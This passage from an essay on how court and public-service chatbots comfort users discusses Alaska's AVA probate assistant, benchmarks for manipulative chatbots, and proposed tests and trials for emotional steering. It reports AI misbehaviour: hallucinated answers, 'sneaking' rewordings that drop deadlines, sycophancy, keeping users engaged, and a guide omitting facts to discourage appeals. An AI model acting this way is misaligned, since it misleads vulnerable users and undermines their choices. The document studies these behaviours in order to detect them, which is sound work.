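The main difficulty was wrong answers. AVA was meant to use only the court's own material, but when testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), described the error to NBC News, and Landymore repeats the account in *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed*. NCSC quotes Souza attributing the delay to "due diligence". Both explanations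 are probably fair, since the diligence consisted largely of finding and fixing such errors.

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate, put each one to AVA, and judged how accurate and clear the answer was. LawDroid then revised the system, and they repeated the process several times, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a webinar with the developers, adds that AVA had inferred legal principles that were wrong. From the start, AVA had worked from question-and-answer pairs drawn from the court's guidance. After finding these errors, the team put every reference and answer through strict legal vetting (*AI as a Gateway to Justice*, part 2). Runyon's second *Chatbots for justice* article (2025) lists a court administrator, a technology chief, a webmaster and two or three lawyers for such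 a project, and says it can take about 30% of each person's time.

The court later cut the list to 15 questions for continuing checks. The long version of *AVA Test Questions* (2026) opens with "Someone died and I need to know what to do?", while the short version opens with "My mom died and I don't know what to do." The second wording is a better test because it is closer to what a bereaved person would type. The short list also includes "I think my brother forced my mom to sign her will", which involves a decision as well as a procedure. A soothing reply could discourage that person from challenging the will, and an indignant one could push them into a family lawsuit. Grading the reply for accuracy and clarity might not reveal either problem.

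### Why the condolences went

Early versions of AVA told people it was sorry for their loss. Testers disliked this, and Souza recalled them saying they were "tired of everybody in my life telling me that they're sorry". The team removed most of these lines because, she said, "from an AI chatbot, you don't need one more."

The court had compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on tone as well as accuracy, and Runyon's first article describes AVA as balancing empathy with clear information. Statements of feeling seem to be the kind of empathy that failed. This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that people value expressions of shared feeling less when they know the reply comes from AI.

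The condolences were tiresome, which is a much smaller fault than being manipulative. Landymore calls them sycophantic, but that isn't quite the right word, because saying sorry for a death doesn't agree with any mistaken belief or favour one way of handling the estate over another.

AVA can still be considerate without them. *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that when someone asks "Do I need to go to court?", AVA asks what kind of probate is involved and what the estate is worth. The developers also aim for language that a child of about 12 could read. For a grieving person who can't face a long legal page, this probably helps more than sympathy.

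But the case is weak evidence about tone in general. Souza recalled in an interview that "everyone said" this, without saying how many testers there were or how many had recently lost someone. Nobody seems to have compared versions with and without condolences to see which people understood better. People in other kinds of trouble may want something different. A widow hears condolences all week, but a tenant ashamed of her unpaid rent may have told nobody, so a sentence from the system might be the only acknowledgment of her fear that she gets.

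AVA's rules also keep it away from the hardest questions. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that users can't upload documents and shouldn't type in anything personal or private. These rules protect users, since the court keeps transcripts, but they limit how far AVA can respond to someone's circumstances. For example, a woman who fears her brother can hardly explain why without breaking them.

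AVA has covered only Alaskan probate since its launch. Each answer links to the court pages it relies on, and the court asks people to check them because AVA may make mistakes. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, has explained that a court can't guarantee perfect answers even after careful testing. Marz had hoped AVA could do what the staff at the court's self-help centre do, but gave that up because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

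The court has mentioned a possible outside audit with a published report, but none seems to have appeared. Some figures are available for Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia. Its accuracy rose from 70% in early trials to 99% after changes to the model, the retrieval system and the human checks, and 79% of the users who gave feedback found it helpful. These figures don't measure whether people made good decisions either.

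Alaska already has a broader standard for its human staff. Chief Justice Susan Carney told the state legislature that the courts train judges and staff so that people feel heard and understood even if they disagree with the decision (Carney (2026), in *State of the Judiciary Address*). Auditors of AVA could also ask users whether they felt heard and understood. But as the research on procedural justice showed, people can feel heard even when nobody with power has heard them, so the auditors would also need to examine what AVA left out.

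### Benchmarks for manipulative chatbots

AI researchers have tested for manipulation more directly, though mostly in general chatbots. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, trying to keep the user talking, and "sneaking" (changing a text's meaning while supposedly just rewording it). The researchers tried the prompts on 14 models and used other AI models to grade the replies. The unwanted behaviour appeared in 48% of conversations on average. Sneaking was the most common (79%) and sycophancy the least (13%).

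Sneaking is the most relevant to the tenant, who might paste in her landlord's offer and ask for a plain-English version. If that version says she must leave "soon" instead of within 14 days, it omits the deadline she needs. The 48% isn't a rate for everyday use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out the behaviour. DarkBench also counts a chatbot's claims to be humanlike as a fault, whatever their effect. This would flag "I would hate to see you go through a hearing", but it can't distinguish a friendly phrase that changes nothing from one that leads someone to lose her home.

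*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a chatbot supports people in running their own lives. It checks, for example, whether the chatbot asks clarifying questions, corrects mistakes, leaves the user's values alone and leaves important decisions to the user. AI models simulated the users and graded the answers. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models had the highest total score but the lowest score for leaving people's values alone, which a deployer looking only at the total would miss.

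The benchmark might mark down good, loyal advice if its grader rewards leaving decisions to the user. For example, suppose the tenant has said that she would pay $3,000 to stay, and the guide replies that contesting fits what she has told it. The benchmark also grades single replies, so it may miss steering that builds up over several.

*HumaneBench*, which Building Humane Technology released in 2025, tested models on about 800 scenarios under three conditions: their default settings, an instruction to put people's wellbeing first, and an instruction to disregard it. Most models became actively harmful when told to disregard wellbeing. Deployers are unlikely to write such a blunt instruction, but the result means that a model's good score doesn't show how a guide built on it will behave under different instructions. A benefits office therefore has to test its own guide with the instructions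 it actually uses.

Developers have since replaced the models tested in these 2025 benchmarks, so the scores are out of date, but the methods are still useful. Two 2026 studies described earlier go further. SPINE followed arguments over as many as 25 turns, but it tested whether models would abandon a fact, not whether they would push someone towards a choice. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured effects on real people and mostly found that extra manipulative tactics made no further difference, which suggests that counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring those effects.

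### Four tests of a guide's replies

A deployer could combine four tests, each for a different fault. This combination is a new proposal. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has yet shown that AI guides that pass it do less harm.

| Test | What it rests on | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the comfort survive disclosure of its purpose? | Manipulation as hidden influence; autonomy as endorsing one's reasons on reflection | Tell people why the deployer chose the wording, then ask whether they still want it and would still choose the same |
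| Does the emotional content favour the deployer's preferred option? | The duty of loyalty; manipulation as indifference to revealing reasons | Send matched messages from people leaning each way, and record which option the comfort supports |
| Are all options and deadlines still stated? | The duty of candour; manipulation as trickery | Check replies to calm and frightened messages against the same list of facts |
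| Can the person correct, refuse or leave? | Manipulation as pressure; relational accounts of autonomy | Have a scripted user object to a fact, decline sympathy, reject the suggested option and say goodbye |

In a disclosure test, the deployer writes down its reason for each comforting line before using it and considers whether the reader would object to that reason. A tenant would probably object to "We use this sentence because more tenants settle after reading it," but hardly to "We describe the hearing because people cope better when they know what to expect." If software picked the line, the deployer should disclose what the software was optimizing for, since there may be no human reason to disclose. The test misses open pressure. Janice's father, who used guilt to make her cancel her trip to New York, would pass because he hid nothing.

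Testers can check for slant by sending the guide pairs of messages that are identical except for the last line, where one tenant leans towards taking the offer and the other towards contesting it. Suppose the guide tells 90 out of 100 tenants who lean towards settling that their choice is understandable, but only 40 out of 100 who lean towards contesting. That 50-point gap is a warning sign of slant but doesn't prove it, because contesting carries the larger possible bill. The testers should run the same messages again after removing the deployer's preference from the guide's instructions. If the gap falls to 10 points, the instruction explains most of it.

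This might well have detected the problem at the benefits office. The office's guide told the claimant that appeals are slow and draining, but told her nothing comparable about living without $3,000.

**Completeness.** For the tenant, the list would include the $1,200, the 14 days, her right to a hearing, her chance of winning, what she would pay if she won or lost, and the filing date. A court's guide that doesn't make predictions can't give her the odds, but it can tell her who might. For the benefits claimant, the list would include how often appeals succeed. A deployer who would rather people didn't appeal may leave that figure off, so an independent adviser should write the list. Testers should also check that the facts come early in the reply.

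**Exit.** The scripted user might write "No, he offered $1,200", "Please just give me the dates", "I've decided to go to the hearing" and "Bye". A good guide corrects the figure, gives her the dates without more sympathy, helps her prepare for the hearing, and lets her leave with at most a reminder of the deadline. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied would often have failed when she said goodbye.

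Some court tools already make it easy to refuse a chat. The Litigant Portal, which a non-profit is building with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota, lets people click through buttons or talk to an AI assistant, and both use the same court content (Frank, 2026, *A Summer of Site Visits*). Someone who doesn't want to discuss her situation with a machine can still get the same information. *Court Chatbots* (Souza and Zarnow, 2024), a guide for courts, describes how the court chatbot in Riverside, California, can transfer people to a member of staff. A man on probation who must use his department's app can't leave it, so no change of wording would make the app pass a test of whether people can refuse.

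A guide should have to pass each of the four tests separately. If a deployer averaged the scores, a guide that wrote kindly could pass even if it didn't tell the person about a deadline.

Deployers also need to repeat the tests. Souza and Zarnow warn that courts have less control over tone with an AI chatbot than with a scripted one, and that its replies may drift until they sound like legal advice. A new model or a small edit to the instructions could similarly change how it comforts people. AVA's list of 15 questions is about the right size for a monthly check, and a court could easily add a frightened and a calm version of each.

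### Measuring the tone effect

These tests examine what the guide writes. To find out what its tone does to people's decisions, researchers need a trial, and the quantity to measure is the tone effect:

Tone effect = P(choice | warm wording, same facts) − P(choice | neutral wording, same facts)

P(choice | warm wording, same facts) is the probability that people make a given choice after reading the warm version. If 60% of tenants sign a settlement after reading the warm version and 50% sign after reading a neutral version with the same facts, the tone effect on signing is 10 percentage points.

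Researchers could recruit consenting tenants who have a settlement offer and randomly assign each one to a warm or a neutral guide. The hardest condition to meet is giving both groups the same facts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models make more mistakes, so a live chatbot might change the facts along with the tone. For a first trial, researchers could more safely write the replies in advance and have a housing lawyer check that both versions contain the same information. Every participant should also get the phone number of a human adviser.

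How many tenants would this take? The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who sign in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%:

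- The first bracket, squared, is 7.85 (before rounding the two figures).
- The second is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.49.
- The difference squared is 0.1² = 0.01.
- So n = 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people in each group and 770 in all.

If a fifth of the participants can't be reached for later interviews, the researchers would need to recruit about 482 per group to have 385 left.

Smaller effects take far more people to detect. A trial would need about 1,562 people per group to detect a rise from 50% to 55%, and one with 385 per group would miss it roughly seven times out of ten. A shift of five points can do real damage, as the earlier example of 1,000 tenants showed, so a deployer shouldn't cite a nonsignificant result from a small trial as proof that its guide doesn't steer anyone.

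### Why more signatures don't prove manipulation

If the trial finds the full ten-point difference, the warm guide may have lulled tenants into giving up their homes. It may instead have calmed tenants who were too frightened to think clearly, some of whom then saw that settling suited them.

The trial can help to separate these explanations if it asks tenants, before they use the guide, how much they would pay to stay. With a 40% chance of winning, settling fits a tenant who values her home at less than $1,650, and contesting fits one who values it more. Suppose each group has 400 tenants. Settling fits 240 of them, and contesting fits the other 160. The last two columns of the table are two different results that the warm guide could produce:

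| | Neutral wording | Warm wording that helps people decide | Warm wording that steers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, when settling fits (of 240) | 140 | 200 | 150 |
| Sign, when contesting fits (of 160) | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| Sign in total (of 400) | 200 (50%) | 240 (60%) | 240 (60%) |
| Make the choice that fits (of 400) | 240 (60%) | 320 (80%) | 220 (55%) |

Tone changes the signing rate by ten points in both cases, but in one, 80 more tenants make the choice that fits their own values, and in the other, 20 fewer do. A tone effect of zero could be just as misleading, since a guide might soothe some tenants into settling and flatter an equal number into pursuing hopeless hearings.

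Fit with stated values is a rough measure because the $1,650 threshold doesn't account for a tenant's savings or her dread of the hearing. Researchers could ask about both and exclude tenants close to the threshold. They should ask before the chat because the guide's tone might change the answers. Detecting a fall in fit from 60% to 55% would also require a large trial, with about 1,530 people per group.

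Understanding is easier to measure. After the chat, tenants could answer a few questions without looking back at it, such as what they would owe if they lost and when their answer is due in court. If the warm group signs more often and understands less, the researchers should suspect that comfort took the place of information. If it understands more, being calm probably helped. Good understanding doesn't rule out pressure, though, because a tenant can know all the figures and still sign to avoid disappointing the guide.

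Researchers should also study regret by asking tenants, perhaps after three months and again after a year, whether they would make the same choice again knowing only what they knew then. Asking "Do you regret it?" would bias the results against contesting, because 60% of tenants who contest lose, and many of them will wish they hadn't tried even if it was a sensible risk. A tenant can't regret an omission she never discovered, so the interviewer should first give her the full list of facts and explain why the deployer chose its wording. This would also try the disclosure test on people who have lived with the decision.

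Before the trial starts, the deployer should publish the largest fall in understanding or fit it would tolerate. If the warm version leads to worse-fitting choices, the deployer should withdraw it, even if people like it and no one meant to steer them. If more people sign but understanding, fit and regret are no worse, the deployer has no good reason to make its guide colder.

Few courts or charities could recruit 770 tenants with settlement offers on their own, let alone 3,000. Those that share software, as the Litigant Portal's courts do, could pool their users. A single court could start with a smaller question. Alaska, for example, could show one short line of condolence to half of AVA's users, then ask all users what they need to do next.
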